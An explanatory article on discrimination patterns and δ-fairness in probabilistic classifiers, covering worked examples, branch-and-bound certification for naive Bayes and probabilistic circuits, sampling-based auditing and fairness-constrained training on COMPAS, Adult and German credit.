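# Guy Van den Broeck's work on discrimination patterns and fairness guarantees in probabilistic classifiers

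## What a discrimination pattern is

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. A probabilistic classifier takes some facts about a person, called features, and returns the chance of a favourable decision. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such predictions treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race, and how to reduce this. Much of this research assumes that the classifier receives the same features for everybody. In practice, some features are missing, for example when an applicant leaves a box on a form empty or a doctor orders only some of the possible tests. A classifier that is fair when it has every feature can be unfair when some are missing.

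Guy Van den Broeck, a professor of computer science at UCLA who directs its StarAI lab, works on classifiers that can be proved fair even when some information about a person is missing. He began this work with YooJung Choi, then his doctoral student and now at Arizona State University, Golnoosh Farnadi, now at McGill University, and Behrouz Babaki, then at Polytechnique Montréal. Meihua Dang and Nikil Roashan Selvam, both former students in the StarAI lab, joined him and Choi for later papers. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea on which the rest builds, which is to look for people whose predicted chance changes a lot merely because they disclosed a sensitive attribute.

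### Predicting from an incomplete file

The 2020 paper works with naive Bayes classifiers. Such a classifier stores the overall chance of a favourable decision, P(d), and for every feature two sets of numbers: how common each value is among people with a favourable decision, and how common it is among everybody else. It is "naive" because it treats all features as independent of one another once the decision is known. To predict, one multiplies the stored numbers and compares two products:

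favourable product = P(d) × P(z₁ | d) × … × P(zₙ | d)

unfavourable product = P(not d) × P(z₁ | not d) × … × P(zₙ | not d)

The predicted chance is the favourable product divided by the sum of the two.

If the value of z₂ is missing, the rules of probability require summing over every value it could have taken. This is trivial in a naive Bayes classifier because the probabilities P(z₂ | d) add up to one over all values of z₂, as do the probabilities P(z₂ | not d), so the factor for z₂ drops out of both products. Nobody has to guess the missing value or train a second model for people who withhold it. One set of stored probabilities therefore contains a separate classifier for every subset of the features, which makes 8 classifiers for three features and 1,024 for ten.

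Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three features. In their example, d can be read as a granted loan, X as a sensitive attribute with values x and not x, and Y₁ and Y₂ as two ordinary facts about the applicant. The overall probability of a loan is P(d) = 0.2. The probability of x is 0.8 among applicants who get a loan and 0.5 among those who do not. For y₁ the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, and for y₂ they are 0.8 and 0.3.

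For an applicant who has disclosed only y₁, the favourable product is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the unfavourable one is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the chance of a loan is 0.14 / 0.22 = 0.636. If the applicant also discloses not x, the products become 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028 and 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.040, and the chance falls by more than 22 percentage points, to 0.028 / 0.068 = 0.412.

### The definition, worked through

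That cost is the discrimination score (the 2020 paper calls it the degree of discrimination):

Δ(x, y) = P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)

Here x stands for the values of one or more sensitive attributes, and y for the values of any other disclosed features, possibly none. Since y can include other sensitive attributes, Δ(x, y) can also measure the effect of disclosing race when sex is already known. A pair (x, y) is a discrimination pattern if the absolute value of Δ(x, y) exceeds a threshold δ chosen beforehand, so gains count as much as losses. A model is δ-fair if no combination of disclosed features forms a discrimination pattern at threshold δ.

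The example network is small enough to list every case.

| Other features on file | Chance, X withheld | Chance, x disclosed | Chance, not x disclosed | Score for x | Score for not x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.091 | +0.086 | −0.109 |
| y₁ | 0.636 | 0.737 | 0.412 | +0.100 | −0.225 |
| not y₁ | 0.077 | 0.118 | 0.032 | +0.041 | −0.045 |
| y₂ | 0.400 | 0.516 | 0.211 | +0.116 | −0.189 |
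| not y₂ | 0.067 | 0.103 | 0.028 | +0.036 | −0.039 |
| y₁ and y₂ | 0.824 | 0.882 | 0.651 | +0.058 | −0.172 |
| y₁ and not y₂ | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.167 | +0.111 | −0.167 |
| not y₁ and y₂ | 0.182 | 0.262 | 0.082 | +0.080 | −0.100 |
| not y₁ and not y₂ | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.009 | +0.013 | −0.014 |

With δ set at 0.2, the network is not δ-fair, because one of the eighteen scores, −0.225 for (not x, y₁), exceeds the threshold in magnitude. An auditor would miss it by checking only the first row, where only the sensitive attribute is known, or only the last four rows, where the files are complete.

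(A footnote in the 2020 paper gives 0.167 as the largest score on complete files, and Choi (2022), in *Probabilistic Reasoning for Fair and Robust Decision Making*, her dissertation, repeats it. The largest is in fact 0.172, for not x with y₁ and y₂. Both are below 0.2, so the conclusion stands.)

Why should an incomplete file be the worst place to be? The appendix to the paper has a formula that explains it. In a naive Bayes classifier the score depends on only two numbers. One is the chance before disclosure, p = P(d | y). The other is the likelihood ratio L = P(x | d) / P(x | not d), which measures how strongly the disclosed value points to a favourable decision:

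Δ = Lp / (Lp + 1 − p) − p

Disclosing the sensitive attribute changes nothing if p is 0 or 1, because the decision is already certain, and has its largest effect somewhere in between. For not x, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the largest drop is 0.225, when p is about 0.61. An applicant who has disclosed only y₁ has p = 0.636, very near that point. Adding Y₂ changes p to 0.824 or 0.333, and the drop is smaller in both cases. The largest drop can be found by hand with three features, but a dozen or more require a search algorithm.

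### How it relates to other definitions of fairness

The first row of the table is a version of statistical parity, the requirement that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Exact parity means P(d | x) = P(d), so a small score when only x is observed means approximate parity. A δ-fair model has this property for every group defined by sensitive attributes, including combinations such as married women over 30. Each combination of sensitive values has a chance of a favourable decision within δ of the overall chance, so any mixture of these combinations does too. Parity between men and women alone does not guarantee parity for the combinations.

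The protection this gives depends on δ and on how common favourable decisions are. In the example only 20% of applicants get a loan, so no group's chance can fall more than 0.2 below the average. Even a lender who refused every applicant with not x would score −0.2 in the first row, which does not exceed the threshold. The actual network's score in that row is also within the threshold, although applicants with not x have less than a third of the others' chance of a loan (0.091 against 0.286). Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022) point out in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* that a fall from 0.15 to 0.05 could be considered worse than a fall from 0.8 to 0.7, although both have the same score. They offer a relative version, P(d | x, y) / P(d | y). Choi and colleagues are more reserved about relative scores. They say that anyone who uses one should have a reason, drawn from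 the application, why the same absolute change does more harm to people with low chances. Such a reason is not hard to find for loans or jobs that few people get.

A model can pass the standard fairness tests without being δ-fair. Selvam and colleagues showed this on COMPAS, a real dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They first applied a repair method proposed by Feldman and colleagues in 2015, which alters the ordinary features so that they correlate less with the sensitive ones. They then fitted probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that represent a joint distribution and can be used to compute probabilities such as P(d | x, y) exactly and fast. At one repair setting, the circuit missed statistical parity by only 0.019 and showed no measurable violation of equalized odds, yet it had 659 discrimination patterns at δ = 0.05, with a highest score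 of 0.225. The circuit fitted to the original data had 3,866 patterns and a highest score of 0.372, so the repair did help.

Equalized odds, the other test in that experiment, requires equal true-positive and equal false-positive rates across groups. Checking it requires each person's true outcome, and the usual form assumes complete features. δ-fairness requires neither, so it can be used where nobody can observe the true outcome, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But because it doesn't take true outcomes into account, a δ-fair model may still make more mistakes about one group than about another.

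Causal definitions of discrimination differ in kind from the discrimination score, which depends only on probabilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for example, defines direct discrimination as a causal influence of a sensitive attribute on the decision that does not pass through other variables. Disclosing x changes only what the classifier infers about the applicant, so two worlds with the same probabilities yield the same score even if their causal histories differ. Choi and colleagues openly accept this limit. They study how sensitive information affects a given classifier and leave aside how the data arose.

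Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. If "similar" means identical in everything except the sensitive attributes, the complete files in the table seem to cover it. δ-fairness keeps the predictions for two such people within 2δ of each other, rather than the δ claimed in the 2020 paper.

### Two applicants, a cut-off and a proxy

The chance with X withheld is an average of the two chances with X disclosed:

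P(d | y) = P(x | y) × P(d | x, y) + P(not x | y) × P(d | not x, y)

δ-fairness keeps each disclosed chance within δ of this average. But one lies above it and the other below, so they can be as much as 2δ apart. The example network shows it. Two applicants both have y₁ and not y₂, and differ only in X. Their chances are 0.444 and 0.167, a gap of 0.278, though both scores (+0.111 and −0.167) are comfortably inside the threshold of 0.2. Anyone who wants a gap of at most δ between two such people can get it by requiring the model to be fair at δ/2.

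The same equation shows how the gap divides between the groups. The rarer a group is among people with the same y, the larger its share. Applicants with not x make up 40% of those with y₁ and not y₂, so their score is 60% of the gap. A very small minority's score is close to the whole gap. When the two groups are equally large, each score is half the gap, which is the lowest the larger of the two scores can be.

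*On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (2025) proposes measuring the gap directly, as the largest change in the prediction that results from altering the private features of a person whose features are all known. This compares two people without averaging. However, the measure does not cover people with missing features, which discrimination patterns were defined to handle.

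Turning probabilities into decisions raises a different problem. The abstract of the 2020 paper describes a pattern as a person receiving "different classifications", but the formal definition compares probabilities, and the size of a change in probability doesn't determine whether the classification changes. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a probability of at least 0.5. An applicant who has disclosed only y₂ has a probability of 0.400 and is refused. Disclosing x as well raises it to 0.516, and the applicant is approved, although the score of 0.116 is well below the threshold δ. An applicant with y₁ and y₂ who discloses not x drops by 0.172 but is still approved. A δ-fair model does guarantee that disclosure can change the decision only for people whose probability was already within δ of the cut-off.

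A cut-off can harm whole groups more than this suggests. Imagine two equally large groups, A and B, and one ordinary feature. Everyone in A has a feature value that gives a chance of 0.5. Half of B have a value that gives 0.1, and the other half have one that gives 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, and group membership adds no information once the feature is known, so every discrimination score is zero. But with a cut-off at 0.6, nobody in A gets a yes and half of B do. Among people for whom a yes would have been right, the cut-off rejects everyone in A and accepts 90% of B, so equalized odds fails too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) as full independence between the model's output and the protected attribute. This example violates that definition even without a cut-off, because the two groups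 have different distributions of chances despite having the same average.

A proxy is an ordinary feature that carries information about a sensitive one. The usual example, which Choi also gives, is a zip code that reveals race. In *Targeted Removal of Unwanted Biases in Probabilistic Circuits*, a student poster from Choi's group, Jojic (2025) argues that the discrimination score misses cases where y is a proxy for x. This is true for a single pair. Suppose y is a perfect copy of x, the groups are equally large, and the chance of a favourable decision is 0.6 for people with x and 0.2 for people without. Once y is known, disclosing x doesn't change the chance of a favourable decision. P(d | x, y) and P(d | y) are both 0.6, so Δ(x, y) = 0 and the sensitive attribute appears to have played no part.

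But δ-fairness covers every pair, including the one with nothing else on file. The overall chance is 0.4, so Δ(x, nothing) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the model fails at any δ below 0.2. The copy can hide the effect of x only where the copy itself is on file. To pass, the model would have to bring the averages of the two groups closer together, and it could not do that while relying on y as heavily as before. (At δ = 0.2 exactly it passes, with a difference of 0.4 between the groups. This is the factor of two again, at its worst because the groups are equal in size.)

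The argument works only if x is in the model. If a designer deletes the sensitive column to make the classifier blind to it but keeps y, the predictions are still 0.6 and 0.2. The model then counts as δ-fair at every threshold, because without x there is no pair to score. An audit for discrimination patterns therefore needs the sensitive data.

It also needs a model that can represent the copying, and naive Bayes cannot, because it treats x and y as independent once the decision is known. A naive Bayes classifier fitted to this population would count the same evidence twice and put the chance for someone with both x and y at 0.77 instead of 0.6. It would therefore give the pair a score of 0.17, when the true score is zero.

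## Proving that a classifier has no discrimination pattern

The example network has only 18 pairs to check, but real datasets have far more. Choi and colleagues tested their search on three datasets that fairness researchers often use:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Records | Sensitive attributes | Other features | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | whether a defendant will reoffend | 48,834 | 4 | 3 | 15 thousand |
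| Adult | income level | 32,561 | 4 | 9 | 11 million |
| German credit | credit risk | 1,000 | 4 | 16 | 23 billion |

The count grows quickly because every feature can be in several states. An ordinary feature with two values has three states, since it can take either value or be missing. A sensitive attribute with two values has five, since it can be missing or have either value already on file (part of y) or newly disclosed (part of x). Four of these sensitive attributes and three of these ordinary features give 14,688 pairs in which at least one sensitive value is newly disclosed, in line with the figure for COMPAS.

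Selvam and colleagues scored every pair on COMPAS in 40.2 seconds for a probabilistic circuit. At the same rate per pair, Adult would take more than eight hours and German credit about two years. Each additional feature at least triples the number of pairs, which limits how much a faster program would help.

### Branch-and-bound search

Choi and colleagues instead use branch-and-bound, a standard way to search a large set without visiting every member. The search starts from an empty file and builds up pairs one feature at a time:

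1. Pick a feature that this branch has not yet dealt with.
2. Add one of its values to y or, if the feature is sensitive, to x. Compute the score of the new pair, and record the pair if the score exceeds δ in absolute value.
3. Compute an upper bound on the score of every pair that further additions could produce. If the bound is at most δ, drop the whole branch. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the new pair.
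4. After trying every value, leave the feature out for good and apply the test in step 3 to the pairs that remain.

If the search finishes without recording a pair, this proves that the model is δ-fair. The proof covers pairs that the search never scored, because it dropped them only after showing that none could exceed δ. This requires an upper bound that is never too low. If the bound is too high, the proof is still valid, but the search is slower because it can prune fewer branches.

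### The bound for naive Bayes

The bound starts from the earlier formula for the score, with the likelihood ratio L written out as α/β. Here α = P(x | d), β = P(x | not d) and γ = P(d | y), the chance before disclosure:

Δ = αγ / (αγ + β(1 − γ)) − γ

Adding ordinary features to y changes γ but, because of the independence assumption, not α or β. It is therefore enough to find the lowest and highest values γ can reach, and the largest score for any γ in that range, without trying every combination of ordinary features.

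Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives the value of γ at which disclosure has its greatest effect. Choi and colleagues give the score at that point as (2√(αβ) − α − β) / (β − α). They leave it there, but the numerator is −(√α − √β)² and the denominator factors as (√β − √α)(√β + √α), so the size of the score simplifies to

largest |Δ| = |√α − √β| / (√α + √β)

The same algebra gives a chance of √β / (√α + √β) before disclosure and √α / (√α + √β) afterwards. These add up to one, so the largest possible change always starts and ends at equal distances on opposite sides of 50%, which means disclosure matters most for borderline cases. In the example network, the worst case for not x is a fall from 0.613 to 0.387, and the best case for x is a rise from 0.442 to 0.558.

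If γ cannot reach the critical value, the largest score occurs at the end of γ's range closest to that value. If more sensitive attributes could still be added to x, the bound uses the values that would raise or lower the probability the most. In a naive Bayes classifier, finding these extremes takes time proportional to the number of features, because each feature can be set separately to the value with the highest or lowest likelihood ratio.

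On the example network at δ = 0.2, the search takes X first and Y₁ second. For x the bound is 0.117, so the search drops that branch after scoring one pair and skips the other eight. For not x the bound is 0.225, so the search continues. Adding y₁ gives a score of −0.225, which the search records as a pattern before scoring the two complete files that contain y₁. With not y₁, the chance before disclosure cannot rise above 0.182 whatever the value of Y₂. This is far below the critical 0.613, so the bound is only 0.100 and the search drops the branch. If the search leaves Y₁ out, the chance cannot rise above 0.400 and the bound is 0.189, so it drops that branch too. The search finds the network's only pattern by scoring 6 of the 18 pairs.

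The simplified formula also gives a quick test that the paper doesn't mention. The largest score is at most δ whenever the likelihood ratio of x is between ((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))² and ((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))², which is between 0.44 and 2.25 for δ = 0.2. If the ratio is in this range for every combination of sensitive values, the classifier is δ-fair and no search is necessary. In the example, x passes with a ratio of 1.6 and not x narrowly fails with 0.4. Failing the test doesn't prove that a pattern exists, because there may be no actual file that comes close to the critical chance.

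### How much the search skips

Choi and colleagues measured what share of the possible patterns their search visited to find the 1, 10 or 100 highest-scoring ones. On COMPAS, it visited between 0.8% and 9.9%. On Adult, it visited about 0.025%, or about 2,700 of 11 million. On German credit, it visited about 1,700 of 23 billion to find the highest-scoring pattern, and about 136,000 to find the top 100.

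They also ranked patterns by divergence score, which reflects both how many people a pattern affects and how strongly. The search again visited only a tiny fraction of all pairs on Adult and German credit, but it visited 39% to 82% of them on COMPAS. This is probably because the bound on the divergence score shrinks as a pattern becomes rarer. With only seven features, patterns can't become very rare, so the search can drop few branches. This matters little in practice because 15 thousand pairs are few enough to enumerate.

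These figures come from searching unfair models for their worst patterns, which is easier than producing a certificate. Once the search has found k patterns, it can drop any branch whose bound is below the lowest score among them, and that score is often well above δ. A certificate requires showing that every branch's bound is δ or lower, which takes more work as δ gets smaller. The search did complete certificates on all three datasets, since the team's training method stops only when the search finds no pattern.

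### From naive Bayes to probabilistic circuits

A certificate for a naive Bayes classifier is of limited use if the features depend on one another in ways that the classifier ignores. Selvam and colleagues therefore extended the search to probabilistic circuits. A circuit is a network of nodes without loops. Each input node at the bottom is a simple distribution over one feature. Product nodes multiply the values from the nodes below them, and sum nodes compute weighted sums. The value at the top is the probability of the facts entered at the bottom.

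The example network can be written as a small circuit. Its top node is a sum with weights 0.2 and 0.8 for the two decisions, and each weight leads to a product node that multiplies the stored probabilities for X, Y₁ and Y₂. For an applicant with only y₁ on file, the inputs for X and Y₂ return 1, and the favourable side gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, as before. Larger circuits have more sums and products below the decision, so features can depend on one another even when the decision is known.

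The search works only on circuits with certain structural properties:

- In a smooth circuit, all the children of a sum node cover the same features.
- In a decomposable circuit, the children of a product node have no features in common.
- In a deterministic circuit, at most one child of each sum node has a non-zero value for any complete file.
- Two circuits are compatible if they are smooth and decomposable and their product nodes split up the features in the same way.

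Smoothness and decomposability are enough to compute a discrimination score with a few passes through the circuit. The bound also requires the decision to be at the top, as in the example, so that the circuit divides into one part for favourable decisions and one for unfavourable ones. These parts must be deterministic and compatible. Selvam and colleagues learned their circuits with Strudel, an algorithm by Dang, Antonio Vergari and Van den Broeck that produces suitable structures.

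The naive Bayes bound doesn't carry over to general circuits, where learning more about y can change how strongly x points to a favourable decision, so α and β no longer stay fixed as the file grows. Selvam and colleagues instead find the highest and lowest values that P(d | x, y) can reach as the file grows, do the same for P(d | y), and take the larger difference between the highest value of one and the lowest value of the other. Their algorithm finds these extremes by going through both parts of the circuit together and comparing the children of matching sum nodes pair by pair. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the circuit's size.

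This bound is valid but much looser because it optimises the two probabilities separately, so the highest P(d | x, y) may belong to one applicant and the lowest P(d | y) to another. In the example network, the bound for x is the difference between 0.882, the chance for an applicant with x, y₁ and y₂, and 0.023, the chance for one with neither y₁ nor y₂. That difference is 0.86, compared with a naive Bayes bound of 0.117. For not x, the bound is 0.81 instead of 0.225. At δ = 0.2, the search could no longer drop the branch for x at the start.

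Selvam and colleagues tested the search on COMPAS, Adult and a newer dataset called Income, which has 195,665 records, two sensitive attributes and six other features. When ranking by Δ, the search visited 1.1 to 2.7 times fewer pairs than enumeration. On Adult it still visited about three quarters of the pairs, whereas the naive Bayes search had visited one in 4,000. The difference in bounds may not explain all of this gap, because the classifiers also differ. When ranking by divergence score, the search visited up to 24 times fewer pairs than enumeration on Adult, but it saved little on Income.

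Visiting fewer pairs doesn't always save time, because computing a bound takes time too. On COMPAS, the search took 24.4 seconds to find the worst pattern, compared with 40.2 seconds for enumeration. It visited 37% of the pairs but took 61% of the time, so each visited pair took about 1.7 times as long. On Income, the search visited more than 80% of the pairs, so with the same overhead per pair it would have been slower than enumeration.

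### Sampling for patterns

An auditor who only wants examples of unfairness doesn't need a complete search and can use a sampling method from Selvam and colleagues. The method starts from an empty file, scores every pair that adding one more feature could produce, and records those that exceed δ. It then picks one of these pairs at random, favouring high scores, and continues from there until the file is complete, repeating the whole process until time runs out. A refined version also records which paths led to high scores in earlier rounds.

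The sampler never computes the expensive bound. In equal time it found more patterns than the exact search on all three datasets, here at δ = 0.05:

| Dataset | Time limit | Patterns, exact search | Patterns, sampling | Top score, exact search | Top score, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3 s | 347 | 751 | 0.224 | 0.223 |
| Income | 5 s | 209 | 1,090 | 0.108 | 0.166 |
| Adult | 600 s | 37,167 | 113,763 | 0.673 | 0.687 |

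On Income and Adult, the sampler also found a higher top score than the exact search found before it timed out. The top score from an unfinished exact search is therefore weak evidence of how bad the worst case is.

But sampling cannot prove that a model is δ-fair. It can miss patterns on paths it did not take, and Selvam and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee of how often this happens. Its speed also varies a lot. On COMPAS it found the worst pattern after examining, on average, 26 times fewer pairs than enumeration, but the standard deviation over ten runs was 54. A single pattern is enough to show that a model is not δ-fair, so it makes sense to sample first and run the exact search only if sampling finds none.

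### Other fairness verifiers

Programs that prove fairness properties existed before this work, but most check averages over groups. *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) takes a decision program and a separate model of the population, and computes increasingly tight lower and upper bounds on the probability of each outcome. In its worked example, a hiring rule uses college rank and experience but not ethnicity, and minority applicants in the population model tend to attend lower-ranked colleges. FairSquare proves that the rule hires minority applicants at less than 90% of the rate for others, and that a revised rule which gives experience five times the weight meets the 90% standard.

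Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2020), in *Justicia*, translate the classifier into a logical formula and compute how likely each group is to satisfy it. Their method can find the most and least favoured combinations of sensitive attributes without listing them all. The result can depend heavily on the population model, as in their example of a decision tree that grants health insurance based on fitness and income and never uses age. If the verifier treats fitness and income as independent of age, people under and over 40 have the same 43% chance of insurance. With the actual distributions for each age group, the chance is 72% for people under 40 and 18% for people over 40. *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) describes a later verifier that handles linear classifiers and also checks some causal measures.

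These tools work on classifiers that the search for discrimination patterns cannot handle, such as decision trees. But a group measure like statistical parity covers only pairs in which only sensitive attributes are observed. The repaired COMPAS circuits would pass such a check because they nearly satisfied statistical parity, yet they still had hundreds of discrimination patterns.

Several recent verifiers check individual fairness instead. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from neural networks that an existing verifier, Fairify, has proved individually fair, then trains them in a way meant to preserve the proof. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, work with probabilistic classifiers and come closer to the discrimination score. Their logic has a rule for adding a fact to the premises without changing the conclusion, and they restrict it by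 checking whether the protected attribute and the prediction are conditionally independent. Such independence means a discrimination score of exactly zero.

Individual fairness usually compares people with complete files, which can miss larger differences between people with incomplete files. In the example network, if two applicants have complete files and differ only in X, their chances differ by at most 0.278. If their files contain only X and y₁, the difference is 0.325. A verifier that allowed differences of up to 0.3 and checked only complete files would therefore approve the network.

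According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), audits use rules of thumb to cope with large models, while formal verification can produce certificates but usually only for models of limited size. The exact search is limited in the same way. The largest circuit in the 2023 experiments had 291 nodes, and the search still takes exponential time in the worst case.

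Another limitation of many verifiers is that they stop at one counterexample. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) instead measures what share of all possible inputs violates fairness, for classifiers that combine many decision trees. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises earlier verifiers for giving no way to tell which counterexamples matter most. The search for discrimination patterns can list every violation if it runs to the end, but Adult has more than a hundred thousand patterns at δ = 0.05, too many to review or correct one by one.

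## Training a classifier without discrimination patterns

### Which patterns to look at first

An auditor who starts with the highest-scoring pattern may be examining one that affects almost nobody. In the naive Bayes classifier that Choi and colleagues trained on COMPAS, the highest-scoring pattern, at 0.42, involves white married women over 30 whose files also show probation and pretrial status. Under the model, they make up 0.02% of the population, or about ten of the 48,834 people in the dataset.

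The divergence score takes into account how many people match a pattern. It is the size of the smallest change to the model that would eliminate the pattern by bringing its discrimination score within δ. Only changes that affect no one outside the pattern count. Size here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

In the example network, 6.8% of applicants have not x and y₁: 2.8% who get a loan and 4.0% who don't. Their discrimination score is −0.225. To bring it to −0.2, the model would have to move 0.24% of all applicants from the second group to the first. This raises the chance of a loan for people with not x and y₁ from 0.412 to 0.447. It also raises the average for everyone with y₁ from 0.636 to 0.647, because they are part of that average. The divergence score is then

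0.028 × ln(0.028 / 0.0304) + 0.040 × ln(0.040 / 0.0376) ≈ 0.00018

The divergence score means little by itself, but it is useful for ranking patterns. On COMPAS, the top pattern by divergence score is married people over 30 about whom nothing else is known. Its discrimination score is only 0.19, but it covers 3.33% of the population, or about 1,600 people. This ranking tends to put small minorities last, however high their discrimination scores are.

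Selvam and colleagues add three kinds of pattern that can summarise a long list:

- A minimal pattern remains a pattern whatever one adds to the file, and no smaller part of it is a pattern.
- A maximal pattern has an incomplete file, and stops being a pattern whatever one adds.
- A Pareto optimal pattern is one that no other pattern equals or beats on both discrimination score and probability.

A circuit trained on COMPAS has 1,164 patterns at δ = 0.1, of which only 28 are Pareto optimal. Its single minimal pattern is people with a low to medium supervision level who disclose that they are not married. For them, the disclosure changes the prediction by more than 0.1 regardless of what else is known about them. Maximal patterns can show which missing fact would bring the effect of disclosure within the threshold. At δ = 0.05, the same circuit has 74 maximal patterns, and none includes the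 supervision level, so adding it to any of those files would bring the effect within 0.05.

Sampling can find Pareto optimal patterns without a complete search. In three seconds, it found 27 of the 38 at δ = 0.05. But patterns that aren't Pareto optimal can concern entirely different people, so an auditor who reads only the Pareto optimal ones could miss a group whose patterns all rank slightly lower on both measures.

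(Choi and colleagues say that the patterns with the highest divergence scores are always Pareto optimal. They were on COMPAS, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If most people with y also have x, changing their outcomes shifts the average they are compared with, so removing the pattern takes a larger change. A pattern can therefore have a high divergence score even if another pattern beats it on both counts.)

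### Fairness as a constraint on training

Choi and colleagues suggest that experts could review the patterns and decide which to remove. They also developed a training method to remove all of them, which a δ-fair model requires.

Training a naive Bayes classifier normally requires only counting. If 80% of the applicants who got a loan have x, then P(x | d) = 0.8. Such proportions are the maximum-likelihood estimates, the stored probabilities that make the data most likely. Fair training maximizes the same likelihood while keeping |Δ(x, y)| ≤ δ for each pair in a list.

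To give this condition to a solver, Choi and colleagues rewrite it using two ratios. One is r = P(x | not d) / P(x | d), which is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of x. The other is s = P(not d | y) / P(d | y), the odds against a favourable decision before disclosure. Disclosing x costs a person at most δ exactly when

((1 − δ)/δ) × r × s − ((1 + δ)/δ) × s − r × s² ≤ 1

A similar inequality limits gains. For not x and y₁ in the example network, r is 2.5 and s is 0.571. At δ = 0.2, the left side is 5.71 − 3.43 − 0.82 = 1.47, so the pair violates the constraint, as expected.

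The left side is a signomial, which is a sum of terms that each multiply a number by powers of positive unknowns. The unknowns are the classifier's stored probabilities, since r and s are products and quotients of them. If none of the numbers were negative, the problem would be a geometric program, and a solver could efficiently find the best solution. Because some are negative, the solver is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, a solution that no small change would improve but that may not be the best overall.

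A constraint for every pair would mean billions of constraints on German credit. Choi and colleagues add them only as needed:

1. Train the classifier without fairness constraints.
2. Search it for the k worst patterns, ranked by discrimination score or divergence score.
3. If the search finds none, stop.
4. Otherwise, add constraints for the patterns found, retrain under all the constraints so far, and return to step 2.

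The last search also certifies that the model is δ-fair, because it tests the finished probabilities regardless of how the solver arrived at them. If the solver gets stuck at a poor local optimum, the model will fit the data less well than some other δ-fair model would, but it will still be δ-fair. The constraints can't contradict one another, because a model in which the sensitive attributes are independent of the decision has a score of zero everywhere and satisfies them all.

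### Why three constraints were enough

Without constraints, the COMPAS classifier has 2,695 discrimination patterns at δ = 0.1. Choi and colleagues removed all of these patterns with three constraints, adding one in each round for the highest-scoring pattern.

This is less surprising given that, in naive Bayes, the likelihood ratio of x doesn't depend on the other evidence. A constraint that forces the ratio closer to 1 therefore shrinks the effect of disclosing x in every case. The closed-form bound on the score determines how close to 1 the ratio must be. If other evidence can make a case borderline, a classifier that is δ-fair with δ = 0.1 must keep the ratio between about 0.67 and 1.49. The pattern with a score of 0.42 requires a ratio of at least 6 or at most one sixth, far outside this range.

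The same cap applies to combinations of sensitive values, whose ratios multiply. Bringing the combinations with the highest and lowest ratios within the range also brings in all the others. A third constraint may have been necessary because each constraint covers one file, and retraining may leave a different file closer to borderline. Choi and colleagues don't list the three patterns, so this is only a likely explanation.

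The cap allows the sensitive attributes little influence. If four of them shift the prediction in the same direction, their ratios can multiply to at most 1.49, or about 1.11 each if the ratios are equal. The solver can also change the probabilities of the ordinary features so that fewer files are borderline.

The Adult and German credit datasets took more work. Their unconstrained models had more than a million discrimination patterns, and removing these patterns took between a few dozen and a few thousand constraints. Lower thresholds tended to need more rounds, and neither way of ranking the patterns was consistently faster.

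### What the constraints cost

Choi and colleagues compared the log-likelihood of three models on each dataset, where a value closer to zero means a better fit. The δ-fair model, with δ = 0.1, scored between the unconstrained model and a model that makes the sensitive attributes independent of the decision, so that they have no effect on predictions.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | δ-fair | Sensitive attributes ignored | Share of the gap given up |
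|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −207,055 | −207,395 | −208,639 | 21% |
| Adult | −226,375 | −228,763 | −232,180 | 41% |
| German credit | −12,630 | −12,635 | −12,649 | 26% |

They describe the δ-fair models as much closer to the unconstrained ones than to the others. This is accurate for COMPAS and German credit but overstates the closeness for Adult, where the δ-fair model assigns each record about 7% less probability on average than the unconstrained model does. The loss is below 1% on the other two datasets. A large loss was unlikely on German credit anyway, since even ignoring the sensitive attributes altogether lowers the log-likelihood by only 19 points over 1,000 records.

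Log-likelihood measures how well a model fits all the features together, so it is a reasonable test for a classifier that must cope with missing features, but it doesn't measure how often the predictions are right. Choi and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy with no features missing, using ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, ten times. They compared their method with two others. The first, proposed by Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer in 2010, trains separate naive Bayes models for different groups and adjusts them towards statistical parity. The second trains an ordinary naive Bayes model on data fully repaired using the method of Feldman and colleagues.

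| Method | COMPAS | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-fair | 0.879 | 0.827 | 0.696 |
| Unconstrained | 0.880 | 0.811 | 0.690 |
| Two naive Bayes models | 0.875 | 0.759 | 0.679 |
| Repaired data | 0.878 | 0.325 | 0.688 |

The δ-fair model beats both rivals on all three datasets and the unconstrained model on two of them. But Choi and colleagues give no majority-class baseline, the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the more common outcome. *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* gives the rarer outcome's share as 24% in Adult and 30% in German credit, so the baselines for those datasets would be about 0.76 and 0.70.

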